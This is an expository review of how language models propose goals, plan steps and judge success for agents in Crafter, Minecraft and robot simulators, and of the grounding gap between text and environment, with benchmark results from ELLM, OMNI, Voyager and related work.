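# Language Models as Task Supervisors for Embodied and Game-Playing Agents, and the Gap Between Text and Environment

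## What task-level supervision is and why it is scarce

Task-level supervision is information about what an agent should attempt, in what order, and whether it succeeded. It does not include the keystrokes or joint movements needed to carry out the task. Agents in video games, simulators and robots need both kinds of information, and for a long time people supplied the task-level part by hand, one task at a time. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025), a paper on an agent that plays commercial 3D games, states that until recently the field had "largely sidestepped" the questions of which task to pursue and how to determine progress towards it. Since 2022 researchers have used language models to answer these questions, because the models can produce goals, plans and judgments of success in almost any quantity.

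### An agent in a survival game

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional research game modelled on Minecraft. The player roams a randomly generated map of forests, lakes and caves, has to eat, drink and sleep, and can make progressively better tools. The example used here comes from early in that progression. The player collects wood from a tree, places a table, and then makes a wood pickaxe, which requires standing near the table with some wood left over.

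The game is the environment, meaning everything outside the agent that responds to its actions. At each step the agent receives an observation. In Crafter, this is a 64-by-64-pixel colour image showing the nearest few cells of the map and, below them, the player's health and inventory. The image captures only part of the world's state, so a lake ten cells away does not appear in it. Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), points out that a single image, such as one of a door, may match many places that call for different actions. The agent then picks an action. Crafter has 17 actions, including moves in four directions, "place table" and "make wood pickaxe", and an action has no effect if the player lacks what it requires. The policy is the part of the agent that maps what it observes to its next action, and is now usually a neural network.

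In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and an algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the expected sum of rewards over an episode (one run of the game, up to the player's death or a time limit). Crafter gives a reward of +1 the first time in an episode that the player unlocks each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, placing a table or making a pickaxe. It also adds or subtracts 0.1 as the player's health rises or falls.

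A policy trained on that sum pursues whatever mix of achievements earns the most reward, so nobody can ask it for a particular one. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), takes the goal as an extra input and gives the probability of action a in situation s given goal g. In the simplest version that Murphy describes, the reward is 1 when the agent has reached g and 0 otherwise. If g is a sentence, the same network can receive "collect wood" now and "place table" a minute later. A person or another system must then choose each goal and judge when the agent has reached it.

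### Why random exploration fails

Suppose the game gives a single reward, 1 point for getting the pickaxe. This reward is sparse, meaning it is zero for almost every situation and action. Training starts from a policy that acts more or less at random, and until it gets its first pickaxe, every attempt scores zero, so the reward gives the algorithm no basis for favoring one attempt over another.

An agent that acts at random can take a very long time to get its first reward. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) describes the simplest case, a chain of N states. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other ends the episode, and only the last state gives a reward. A random policy reaches the end with probability 1/2^(N−1), so it needs 2^(N−1) episodes on average to get its first reward. That is 1,024 episodes for ten correct choices in a row,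 about a million for twenty, and about a billion for thirty. The number grows faster with more actions per state: with 17 actions and one right choice each time, five steps take about 1.4 million episodes.

A real game is more forgiving than the chain, since a wrong move rarely ends the episode and there is more than one route to a tree, but the chances of completing each successive step still multiply. Hafner's random agent collected wood in about a quarter of episodes, placed a table in fewer than one in five of those, and made a pickaxe in about one in fifteen of the episodes with a table. The table below compares its results with those of other agents and human experts.

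| Share of episodes with the achievement | Random actions | Novelty reward (RND) | Game reward (PPO) | Game reward (DreamerV2) | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 24.4% | 49.6% | 83.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Place table | 4.4% | 16.7% | 66.1% | 85.7% | 100% |
| Make wood pickaxe | 0.3% | 2.5% | 21.1% | 59.6% | 100% |
| Collect stone | 0.0% | 0.6% | 3.0% | 42.7% | 100% |

PPO and DreamerV2 are general-purpose learning algorithms, here trained on Crafter's own rewards for a million steps. Their percentages cover every training episode, including early ones in which the agents played poorly, so they understate what the final policies could do. RND ignores the achievements and rewards the agent for unfamiliar images. This helps with the early achievements, but the benefit soon fades because most novelty is useless, as *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large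 Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) explains. Television static or moving leaves, for example, can supply an agent with new images forever.

Rewarding the intermediate achievements works much better, but a person had to think of all 22 and write code to detect them. It also works only if the agent can reach the first one by chance. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) trained agents on Minecraft itself, using mouse and keyboard at 20 actions a second. Collecting a single log while already facing a tree takes 60 attack actions in a row. A policy that attacks at random half the time manages this with probability (1/2)^60, less than one in a billion billion. Practised players need about 1,390 actions to make wooden tools, and more than half the time they need over 24,000 to make a diamond pickaxe. Even with a reward for every item on the way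 to the diamond pickaxe, an agent that started from a random policy earned almost nothing and never learned to collect logs reliably.

Delay makes the problem worse because most algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below 1 for each step of waiting. In Murphy's example, with a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps ahead counts as 0.86. At 1,390 steps, it would count as less than a millionth. Designers can move the factor closer to 1, but the algorithm then has to work out which of the 1,390 actions led to the reward.

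### Why people cannot supply it for thousands of tasks

The obvious remedy is a dense reward, which gives the agent small rewards for approaching the tree, facing it and hitting it. This often works. In *MineDojo*, a suite of thousands of Minecraft tasks, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared agents rewarded only on success with agents given a hand-written dense reward. Success rose from 0.0% to 62.8% at milking a cow and from 0.0% to 52.3% at shearing a sheep, although these are averages over three training runs that varied a great deal. At fighting a spider, agents succeeded 47.8% of the time even without the dense reward and 87.5% with it, because a sparse reward is enough to get started when success is likely by accident. Yet Fan and colleagues wrote dense rewards for only a small subset of their 1,581 automatically checkable tasks, because careful ones take too much work to write.

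Reward functions are also hard to get right. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) explains that a reward that is easy to optimise may favour the wrong behaviour, while one that matches the designer's intent, such as a flag for completion, may be too sparse to learn from. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. In a separate test, 30 experts designed a reward for a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the aim is to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

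Even so, 53% of the experts wrote rewards whose best policy did something other than the task. For example, if "hungry but not thirsty" earns at least as much as either of the well-fed states, the best policy is to stand at the water and keep drinking. Booth and colleagues attribute some of the errors to experts grading each situation on its own merits, whereas the algorithm adds the grades up over time. Since so many experts made errors with only four numbers to set, writing thousands of reward functions by hand does not look promising.

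Some tasks have no simple reward function. Fan and colleagues wrote 216 "creative" tasks, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside, for which no straightforward program can check success. They judged even writing the task list by hand "not scalable".

Demonstrations remove the need for a reward, because the policy learns by imitating people who perform the task, but they take many hours of human work. Baker and colleagues paid Minecraft players $20 an hour and spent about $90,000 on the 4,500 hours of recordings behind their results. To get more data, they trained a model on part of these recordings to infer which keys a player had pressed, then used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video. Paying players to record that much would have cost more than a million dollars. The resulting policy could chop trees and occasionally craft a table, but its only input was past images,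 so users could not tell it which task to do.

Robots have no comparable stock of free video with known joint movements. For RT-2, a robot-control model Google announced in 2023, workers steered 13 robots by remote control through more than 130,000 tasks over 17 months (Lee, 2026, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*). That is about 590 tasks per robot per month.

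Attaching instructions to demonstrations takes even more labour. In one procedure, the SIMA Team used two people per recording, a "Setter" who gave instructions and a "Solver" who played, so that each instruction came before the corresponding behaviour. Having a single player annotate the recording afterwards requires fewer people, but the annotations then describe what happened, which may not be what the player was trying to do.

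Someone then has to judge whether each attempt succeeded. In research simulators, the SIMA Team could read this from the simulator's internal state, which commercial games generally do not expose. For those games, engineers wrote checks for on-screen text, pixel colours or particular key presses, but these checks miss outcomes that leave no such trace. For the remaining tasks, people watched the videos, and the team collected five ratings for each one because raters disagree. Human rating is feasible for a final evaluation but not as a training signal. The reinforcement-learning run of Baker and colleagues produced about 14 billion frames, which would take one person 22 years to watch continuously at normal speed.

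### What a language model adds

A person playing an unfamiliar survival game already knows that trees give wood, tools need materials and lava is dangerous, so they don't search at random. Much of this knowledge is written down in wikis, tutorials and forum posts, and language models have learned a lot of it in training.

Written knowledge covers which goals are worth pursuing. Du and colleagues give the example that chopping a tree is a sensible goal but drinking one is not. Written knowledge also covers the order of steps. When Fan and colleagues asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, how to bring a pig into the Nether (a separate underworld in Minecraft), it answered that the player should find a pig, put a lead on it and take it to the portal, and the pig would then go through. Written knowledge also covers what success looks like, for instance that a player who has made a pickaxe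 should have one in the inventory.

This kind of knowledge can greatly reduce the number of attempts an agent needs to complete the chain. Suppose each of ten even-odds steps becomes a goal with its own reward, and the agent retains each step once it finds it. The agent then needs about 20 attempts in all, compared with 1,024 for blind search. The assumption of perfect retention is generous, but an agent that forgot a good deal would still need fewer attempts than blind search.

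Researchers use language models in three roles, which apply at different stages of the pickaxe example. The first is proposing goals, before the agent has any task. Given a description of the scene (grass, a tree, a cow, an empty inventory), the model suggests "chop the tree" or "eat the cow", and the agent practises that. The second is planning steps, once someone has asked for the pickaxe. The model lists the wood, the table, more wood if needed and the pickaxe, and a goal-conditioned policy receives the items one at a time. SayCan, a Google robot system from 2022, is a well-known early example. The third is judging or labelling behaviour after the attempt. The model judges from a caption or a video whether the table is in place, and that judgement becomes the reward. Alternatively, it writes a new instruction for the recording, so that a failed attempt at a pickaxe becomes a usable example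 of "place a table".

Before 2022, most researchers who gave their agents goals chose those goals themselves, as target images or sentences. In 2022, Fan and colleagues had GPT-3 write 302 of their creative tasks, and a year later Du and colleagues rewarded agents in Crafter for reaching goals that a language model had suggested. By the end of 2025, the SIMA Team was using foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as Google's Gemini, to set the tasks, play the game and score the result.

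A model that takes only text depends on a person or another program to describe the scene. A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images or video. Lee's example is Google's PaLM-E, from March 2023, which produced English commands such as "move the blue block to the left". A second, smaller model on the robot turned them into movement. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM trained further on demonstrations to output actions, so it can serve as the policy itself. RT-2, which Google built from PaLM-E, produced a string of numbers for the position, rotation and grip of the robot's hand. It then produced a new string for each new camera image, often dozens of times for one task.

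A language model outputs text, but the agent works with pixels, joints and game rules. The model can describe things that the agent cannot perceive, do or verify, and this mismatch is the grounding gap.

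## How text about an environment can fail to match it

A language model that supervises an agent depends on two translations. One turns the state of the environment into text or images for the model, and the other turns the model's answer into actions for the agent. The grounding gap can arise in either translation, or in what the model has learned about how such environments work.

Text about an environment can fail to match it in four ways, illustrated here with Crafter. In a perception mismatch, the description omits or misstates part of the scene. If it leaves out a table three cells away, the model will propose building another. In an affordance mismatch, the step is sensible but the agent cannot do it now, as when the model proposes "place table" to a player with no wood. In a dynamics mismatch, the model predicts the wrong consequence of an action. For example, it directs the player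 to sleep on open grass, predicting rest, but a zombie attacks. In a verification mismatch, the text reports a success that never happened. For example, "place table" has no effect because the player has run out of wood, but the model moves on to the pickaxe as if the table were there.

### From scene to text, and from text to action

The most accurate way to turn a scene into text is a template. In *Mars*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2024) used one to let GPT-4 play altered versions of Crafter. A program fills in the coordinates of nearby objects, the player's condition and the inventory. This works because a program can read a game's state directly, which it cannot do in a real kitchen. For camera images, a detector or a VLM can list the kinds of object in view, as in *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for planning in simulated environments. Such a list does not show whether a cup is dirty. A captioner,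 usually a VLM, writes a free description that could mention the dirt, but it has to guess which details will matter. Games also display event messages, such as a pop-up for a new item, but only for events the designers chose to announce.

The simplest interface for turning a model's text into actions is a fixed list of skills. In *RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a set of questions about robot tasks, each step of a plan is a function such as pick_up(object) or move_to(object, target). A model can also write a program that calls the robot's functions. Code allows loops and calculations, but it can run without error and achieve nothing. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) describes agents that repeated valid code while their goals stayed unmet. In *SIMA 2*, the model writes text in a set format, and a parser turns it into key presses and mouse movements.

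### Executable plans and sensible plans

Early language models often wrote whatever steps a person might write instead of keeping to the list of permitted ones. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang and colleagues (2022) translated each free-text step into its nearest permitted equivalent. They worked in VirtualHome, a simulated household with 47,522 permitted steps, such as "open fridge".

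The model first writes a step in its own words. A second, smaller model converts that step and every admissible step into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when sentences have similar meanings. The program then picks the admissible step whose embedding is closest in direction to the original's. That step replaces the model's wording in the prompt, so the model writes the next step as a continuation of one the simulator can run.

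Huang and colleagues measured whether the simulator could run each plan and whether people who read it judged it correct. With GPT-3's own wording, only 7.8% of plans ran, although people judged 77.9% correct. After translation, 73.1% ran and people judged 66.1% correct. Almost all of the original plans had failed to run, mostly because the simulator could not interpret their wording, since most made sense to a reader. Correctness fell by about 12 points because translation forces each step into a fixed vocabulary. If that vocabulary has no step for wiping a table, the nearest match may be a step for touching it, and the plan runs without cleaning anything.

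The planner also wrote its steps without any input describing what was in the house. *Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models* (2022) built on this work by giving the planner information about the objects around it. The paper reports increases of 310% in executability and 147% in correctness over a strong baseline. A plan counted as correct if it left the simulated house in the right state, which is a stricter test than whether the plan reads well.

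### Descriptions that leave out what matters

*PRISM* measures how much faulty descriptions hurt an agent's performance by changing the source of the object lists while keeping the planner the same. On 45 tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded 74.0% of the time with true lists from the simulator, 72.0% with 20% of the objects deleted at random, and 64.0% with 40% deleted. With lists from a VLM, it succeeded 62.0% of the time. The two-point difference between the VLM and the 40% deletion is about one task, so the VLM was not clearly worse. Still, *PRISM* gives a plausible reason why the VLM's errors would hurt more than their number suggests. Random deletions change from one moment to the next, so the agent gets another chance to notice a missing object, whereas a VLM tends to miss the same kind of object every time.

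Captions can lose far more information. *SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 870 household tasks, many of which depend on something the instruction leaves out, such as which dishes are dirty. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, succeeded on 42.1% of tasks when it saw the images, compared with 95.4% for people. When it received captions instead, it succeeded on only 14.1%, even though it had written the captions itself. It had written them without seeing the instruction, so nothing prompted it to mention details such as a dirty plate. With black images, it succeeded on 6.1% of tasks but still performed 41.5% of the actions in a reference solution. The instruction and general knowledge are enough to produce much of a normal routine, but not the steps that depend on the particular kitchen.

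This makes written plans a poor test of perception. In *RoboBench*, GPT-5.4 scored 70.9 for long plans when it saw the scene and 73.7 when it did not. Another model graded these plans by simulating their execution in text, and a plan based on what kitchens are usually like evidently scores well. Images raised the score from 38.5 to 50.8 when the instruction was indirect, such as "I'm thirsty". They helped most on questions about the scene itself, where GPT-5.4 scored 56.2% with images and 27.1% without.

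### Steps the agent cannot carry out

What an agent can do with an object depends on the agent's body as well as the object. Most instructions are written for people, so they can include steps that a robot can't do, such as reaching the back of a shelf with a short arm. To account for this, Google's SayCan weights each proposed step by the estimated chance that the robot can do it.

Models can get some of this knowledge from a picture. Luo and colleagues asked models to choose among several marked options for where to grip an object, how to move it or where to park the robot. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85.7%, slightly above the human score of 82.6%, while GPT-5.4 averaged 46.4%. But choosing a marked point is easier than producing one that an arm can reach. According to *Mind2Act World* (2026), a robot-manipulation benchmark, GPT-6 Astra often gives up after its motion planner rejects the arm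 positions the model requested.

The SIMA Team's test of untuned models shows that an agent with good general knowledge may still be able to do very little. The team gave ordinary Gemini models the same keyboard-and-mouse tasks as SIMA 2, across ten training environments, and worked hard on the prompts. Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%. SIMA 2, a Flash-Lite model with further training on gameplay, came close to human players, so what the untuned models lacked was practice at turning intentions into key presses.

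That result dates from December 2025, and later models do far better at acting. *RoboQuest* (2026) is a benchmark in which robots must search, inspect and test to find hidden information. It reports that frontier models reliably perform the required physical skills when given that information, but still fail most episodes when they have to find it themselves.

### Wrong predictions and altered rules

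A model may interpret the scene correctly, choose a possible action and still be wrong about the action's effect. *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (2025) tested whether a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, could list what a player needs to obtain each of 75 Minecraft items. It named the right types of ingredient for 23% of them, and both the right types and quantities for 8%. Minecraft is among the best-documented games in the world, yet the small model had learned its recipes only approximately. Larger models are more accurate about the game.

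*Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (Lu, Gao et al., 2026) poses similar questions about first-person videos of kitchen and factory work. GPT-6 Astra scored 46.3% on whether an action's preconditions held and 39.7% on what the action would change. Lu and colleagues picked their hardest types of question, so the model would be wrong less often in ordinary use than these scores suggest. But predicting effects was still the weakest of the four areas they tested.

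Such scores cannot show whether a model understands a game or relies on text about it. Researchers test for this by changing the game. In *Mars*, Tang and colleagues altered three parts of Crafter: the terrain (lava may be safe to walk on), the survival rules (cows may attack) and the task dependencies (what each material yields and what each object requires). In one world, mining stone produces diamonds and making a table requires two diamonds. The table below gives average rewards under Crafter's usual scoring. One of the two GPT-4 agents reasons before each action, while the other writes plans several steps long and reuses those that worked. DreamerV3 is trained from scratch in each world by reinforcement learning.

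| World | GPT-4, step by step | GPT-4, stored plans | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Crafter | 7.7 | 8.0 | 11.5 |
| Altered terrain | 7.4 | 9.5 | 9.3 |
| Altered survival rules | 6.4 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| Altered task dependencies | 5.0 | 1.5 | 8.8 |
| Altered survival rules and dependencies | 1.5 | 2.3 | 9.6 |
| All three altered | 0.7 | −0.5 | 5.1 |

Some of the altered worlds may be harder for any agent. DreamerV3's results are a rough check on this because it starts with no knowledge of ordinary cows or tables. Its reward also falls by more than half when all three parts change, so that row is weak evidence about prior knowledge. The row with altered survival rules and dependencies is stronger evidence, because DreamerV3 loses about 2 points there and the step-by-step GPT-4 agent loses about 6. The comparison is imperfect, since DreamerV3 trained for a million steps in each world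 and GPT-4 had a few episodes at most. The GPT-4 figures also come from only nine runs per world.

Tang and colleagues then gave the step-by-step agent the true rules in writing. Its reward in that world rose from 1.5 to 4.9, still below the 7.9 it earned in standard Crafter with the rules supplied. So not knowing the rules accounted for about half of the loss, and the rest remained with the correct rules in the prompt.

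Models newer than GPT-4 have related trouble. *SciGame* (2026) asks models to discover laws from observations, where some laws are real and others are altered. Models can recover many of the real laws from four observations. On a set of altered laws about time, GPT-6 Astra's best result was only 16.7%, which it reached when it chose its own observations. *SciGame* attributes the difference to familiar knowledge, which helps a model guess a real law but makes it harder for the model to accept an altered one.

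Changing names without changing rules has much less effect. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe by replacing X and O with other letters, dropping the game's name and, in other versions, describing the board differently. Models played about as well as before, and they often identified the game from its rules in their written reasoning. In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a set of text games, ordinary names gave no reliable advantage over meaningless syllables. By design, names in these games had no link to the rules, so a large enemy might require a small weapon. Together, these tests suggest that models do more than match familiar words. They cope with new labels on a familiar structure but have more difficulty when a familiar-looking object behaves unexpectedly.

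Language models can also notice an object's role and fail to act on it. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) compared people with a language model on a puzzle from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games that come without instructions. The player has to step on a tile to change the colour of a key before taking the key to the goal. In all four of the model's games, its notes mentioned the new colour tile, and one called it a "color wheel". In three of them, the player walked to the goal with a key of the wrong colour and lost a life. All seven human players went to the colour tile first.

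### Reports of success that did not happen

Text is least reliable when it describes what the agent has just done, because a plausible next sentence after "place the table" is that the table is in place, even if the action failed. An extreme case occurred in *Lomekwi* (2026), a text environment in which agents discover how tools work, which replaced object names with invented words such as "skond" to stop models from relying on prior knowledge. In some episodes, Claude Opus made up a fantasy game around these words, with magical objects that did not exist and victory messages that the environment had never sent. The model still solved 24 of 40 episodes, mostly by brute force.

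A model supervising a robot can be wrong about more things, because a gripper can slip without any message reporting it. In the household tasks of Wei and colleagues, a rule-based program carries out every skill, then returns images and a message that the call has finished. It sends the same message even if it rejected the request, so the model has to work out from the images whether anything changed. The model also has to decide when to stop. Stopping too early ended 30% of GPT-6 Astra's failed episodes and about half of those of most smaller models. GPT-6 Astra also sometimes stopped too late. It would have succeeded on another 11.7% of tasks if it had stopped the first time the goal was met, instead of continuing until it undid its work or ran out of turns.

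To find out which information the models lacked, Wei and colleagues gave them one kind of accurate information at a time. Giving the models the true state of every visible object raised their success rate by 2.1 to 3.6 percentage points. Telling them only whether their last action had worked raised it by 6.8 to 12.4 points, at least three times as much for every model. Wei and colleagues caution that the two hints differ in how much they reveal, so the comparison does not rank the underlying abilities.

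*RoboQuest* classifies failures differently, by the earliest mistake the agent never repaired, but its results support the same conclusion. Failed movements account for 19% to 23% of failures and unwanted side effects for 7% to 13%. In the rest, roughly two thirds, the agent either never looked for the evidence it needed or had it in view and made the wrong decision. As models get better at moving a robot, a larger share of the remaining failures comes from not knowing what to check.

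Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, surveyed 64 benchmarks for computer and robot agents and found that only 5 directly assess whether an agent can anticipate the effects of its actions, and only 3 whether it can verify the outcome. Benchmarks that test abilities separately often use different tasks for each one, so the cause of a low score is unclear. *Mind2Act World* acknowledges that a poor score on its tasks that combine reasoning and movement might reflect the combination or just the tasks' greater length. Changing one input on the same task, as Wei and colleagues did, gives firmer evidence of the cause.

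### Whether text alone can carry meaning

Philosophers and linguists debated a version of this gap before language models were used to control agents. In "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition would lead only to more Chinese words, never to the things they refer to. Harnad proposed tying a basic set of symbols to the ability to recognise objects through the senses, and building the other symbols from them.

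The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in "Climbing towards NLU" (2020). They defined meaning as the relation between the form of an utterance and what the speaker intends to convey, which usually concerns something outside language. They argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn this relation because it never observes what speakers intend to convey. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other person asks how to make a weapon from sticks to fight off an attacking bear, it cannot give a useful answer because it has never connected the word "stick" to a stick.

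Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply in "Meaning without reference in large language models" (2022) that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, and text is full of those relations. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick offered experimental support in "Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces" (2022). They showed GPT-3 a few examples of directions in small text grids, and it could often apply related direction words not covered in the examples. Bender and Koller's argument also concerns training on form alone, so it does not apply in the same way to VLMs, which learn from images too.

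The dispute matters most for perception, since it concerns whether "table" refers to the table in front of the agent. It also bears on dynamics, because Piantadosi and Hill's reply implies that a model can learn from text how things usually affect one another. *Mars* suggests a limit to that knowledge, because its worlds break those usual relations. The dispute has much less to do with affordance and verification. A person directing a robot by telephone knows what "table" means but still cannot tell that the gripper has slipped unless someone reports it.

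## Proposing goals for an agent to practise

Du and colleagues' method, ELLM (Exploring with LLMs), rewards an agent for reaching goals that a language model generates. The agent gets no reward from the game itself while it practises these goals. The aim is for the agent to be able to do many useful things before it starts its first real task.

### How a suggestion becomes a reward

At each step in Crafter, a program called the state captioner fills in a template with the kinds of object in view, the object the player is facing, the inventory and any need such as hunger. The prompt contains this description, the verbs the game accepts and a question about what the player should do. The language model, OpenAI's Codex, generates a list of short goals. The program deletes any goal the agent has already achieved in the current episode.

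The agent then acts, and a second program, the transition captioner, describes what it just did in a caption c. An encoder E turns the caption and each goal into embeddings, and the program compares their directions by cosine similarity:

Δ(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖)

The reward r is the highest similarity between the caption and any remaining goal, provided it exceeds a threshold T:

r = maxᵢ Δ(c, gᵢ) if maxᵢ Δ(c, gᵢ) > T, and r = 0 otherwise

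Suppose the player in the pickaxe example has an empty inventory and is facing a tree, with grass and a cow nearby. The model suggests "chop tree", "chop grass" and "attack cow". The player has already chopped grass in this episode, so the program deletes that goal. The agent chops the tree, and the caption reads "chop tree". The caption's similarity is 1 to "chop tree" and perhaps 0.4 to "attack cow", so the reward is 1. On the next step the program deletes "chop tree" too. The inventory now contains wood, so the model can suggest placing a table, and the agent earns another reward if it places one.

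The last step of the example fails because Codex never suggested making a wood pickaxe. An agent trained this way gets no reward for making one, even when it is beside a table and has enough wood. Codex dates from 2021, and a newer model would probably suggest the pickaxe, but the same failure can occur in any game where a model's knowledge is imperfect.

### Results in Crafter and Housekeep

Du and colleagues made Crafter harder to explore by replacing its all-purpose "do" action with combinations of a verb and a noun, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260 and allowed nonsensical ones such as "drink furnace". They also made tables require fewer materials and enemies easier to kill. ELLM agents unlocked about 6 of the game's 22 achievements per episode, while agents trained with three methods that reward only novelty unlocked fewer than 3. Even an "oracle" that suggested every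 sensible goal, and no others, reached only about 9.

One of the novelty methods is an especially useful comparison. Like ELLM, it rewarded each goal only once per episode, but it accepted any verb–noun combination as long as the agent was facing the right object, so it rewarded drinking a tree as well as chopping one. The gap between 3 and 6 is therefore good evidence that leaving out senseless goals helps.

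Codex left out many of them, but not all. About 65% of its suggestions were sensible and possible in the scene, 14% did not fit the scene, 16% made no sense (such as "mine grass") and 5% were impossible in Crafter. Among the goals that earned rewards, the share that made no sense rose to 32%. The reward had a built-in verification mismatch because the program counted an action as successful if the agent tried it in front of the right object. An agent could therefore earn a reward for "mining" grass, or for "mining" stone without a pickaxe.

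Deleting achieved goals was essential. Without that step, agents repeated a few easy goals and explored little else. Bad captions did less harm. When Du and colleagues replaced the transition captioner with one trained on 847 human descriptions and 900 synthetic ones, ELLM's performance fell but remained relatively good. With the new captioner, agents were never rewarded for chopping grass, because people had described the result ("You collected a sapling") and not the action. Agents were also often rewarded for achievements they had not unlocked, especially when the achievements' names shared a word such as "wood".

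The practice also helped with later tasks, but continuing to train the practised policy on a new Crafter task worked badly because agents quickly unlearned what they knew. Training a new agent and replacing half of its random exploratory actions with actions from the old policy worked better. ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven test tasks, but results varied widely between runs.

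Housekeep, a simulated household, tests the same idea with simpler actions such as turning, moving forward and picking things up. The agent has to put five misplaced objects where people would put them. The model answered a yes-or-no question about each pair of object and location, such as whether a vase belongs in the kitchen sink. Across four scenes, it correctly rejected 88% to 94% of wrong locations and accepted 50% to 88% of right ones. ELLM put more objects in the right place than the novelty methods did in three of the four scenes, and its lead was largest in the two where the model recognised right locations best. This pattern is consistent with the model's knowledge causing the improvement, although four scenes are limited evidence.

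### Goals that are new, sensible and within reach

A good practice goal has to be new to the agent, worth learning and possible now. ELLM ensures novelty with its list of achieved goals but relies on the language model for the other two, and the model receives a description of the scene but nothing about the agent's skill. It can therefore propose "attack skeleton" when a skeleton is in view, even if the agent has not yet learned to walk towards things.

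Learning progress, the recent change in an agent's success rate on a task, is a standard way to measure what is within reach. If success at collecting stone has risen from 10% to 30%, the agent is learning and more practice will probably help. If the rate has stayed at 0% or 100%, more practice is probably wasted. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) measures learning progress as the absolute difference between two running averages of the success rate, one of which responds more slowly. A falling success rate also counts as progress under this measure, so the agent returns to tasks it is forgetting. *OMNI* also adjusts the averages to give more weight to changes at low success rates.

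Learning progress does not measure whether a task is useful. An agent can make steady progress forever at arranging cutlery in slightly different ways. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave a language model a list of the tasks the agent could already do well and asked which others people would find interesting to learn next. They multiplied the sampling weight of every task the model labelled boring by 0.001. If "make stone pickaxe" and "collect 7 wood" show equal progress and the model labels only the second boring, the agent practises the first a thousand times as often.

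The test in Crafter combined 15 ordinary tasks with 90 repetitive ones, such as collecting 2 to 10 pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. A second test used BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to a red ball". The table gives the median of ten runs and counts a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

| | Random choice of task | Learning progress | Learning progress and interestingness |
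|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Crafter tasks learned (of 15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Ordinary and repetitive Crafter tasks learned (of 105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Average success on ordinary Crafter tasks | 10% | 52% | 78% |
| BabyAI tasks learned (of 1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |

Choosing tasks at random did badly in Crafter because about 91% of them were impossible. Choosing them by learning progress avoided the impossible tasks but spent much of the agent's time on repetitive ones. With the interestingness filter, the agent also learned more of the repetitive tasks, although it rarely practised them, presumably because an agent that can collect wood once needs little more training to collect it five times.

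Zhang and colleagues also tried a perfect filter, which used their own labels for which tasks were interesting. It did almost no better than the language model. In the main Crafter test, however, a one-line rule that rejects any task containing a number would have separated the interesting tasks from the boring ones just as well. Filtering with the language model also helped when the boring tasks were synonyms ("gather wood") or combinations of other tasks, which are harder to catch with a simple rule. These experiments are stronger evidence for filtering than for using a language model to do it.

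Voyager, a Minecraft agent, relies on the language model to judge all three qualities. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the player's inventory, equipment, health, position and surroundings, plus lists of the tasks it had completed and failed. They prompted GPT-4 to aim for varied discoveries but avoid tasks that were too hard. An agent in a desert, for example, might be told to harvest cactus before it gets any task that needs iron.

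Voyager has GPT-4 write a program for each task instead of training a policy. The programs use ready-made functions for moving, mining and crafting. The system runs each program and returns any errors and game messages to GPT-4, which revises the code. GPT-4, under a separate prompt, also judges whether the task is complete. After four failed rounds, the system moves on to another task. If the task is complete, the program is added to a skill library, indexed by an embedding of its description. For each later task, the system retrieves the five most relevant programs for GPT-4 to build on.

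In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents tested. That comparison is not very informative about goals, because the other agents were built for text tasks and were given only the general aim of exploring. A better test varied the source of Voyager's own tasks. It found 93% fewer items when the tasks came in random order, and it also did worse with a curriculum that people wrote in advance than with GPT-4's. The skill library was also useful in a new world. Starting there with an empty inventory, Voyager made a diamond pickaxe in all three attempts, after an average of 19 rounds. Without the library, it succeeded in two of three attempts, after an average of 36 rounds.

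In Voyager, GPT-4 sometimes proposed crafting a "copper sword", which did not exist in the game. Voyager wastes little time on such a goal because it gives up after four rounds. A system that trains a policy on every goal would waste more, unless it uses a measure like learning progress to detect that the agent never improves.

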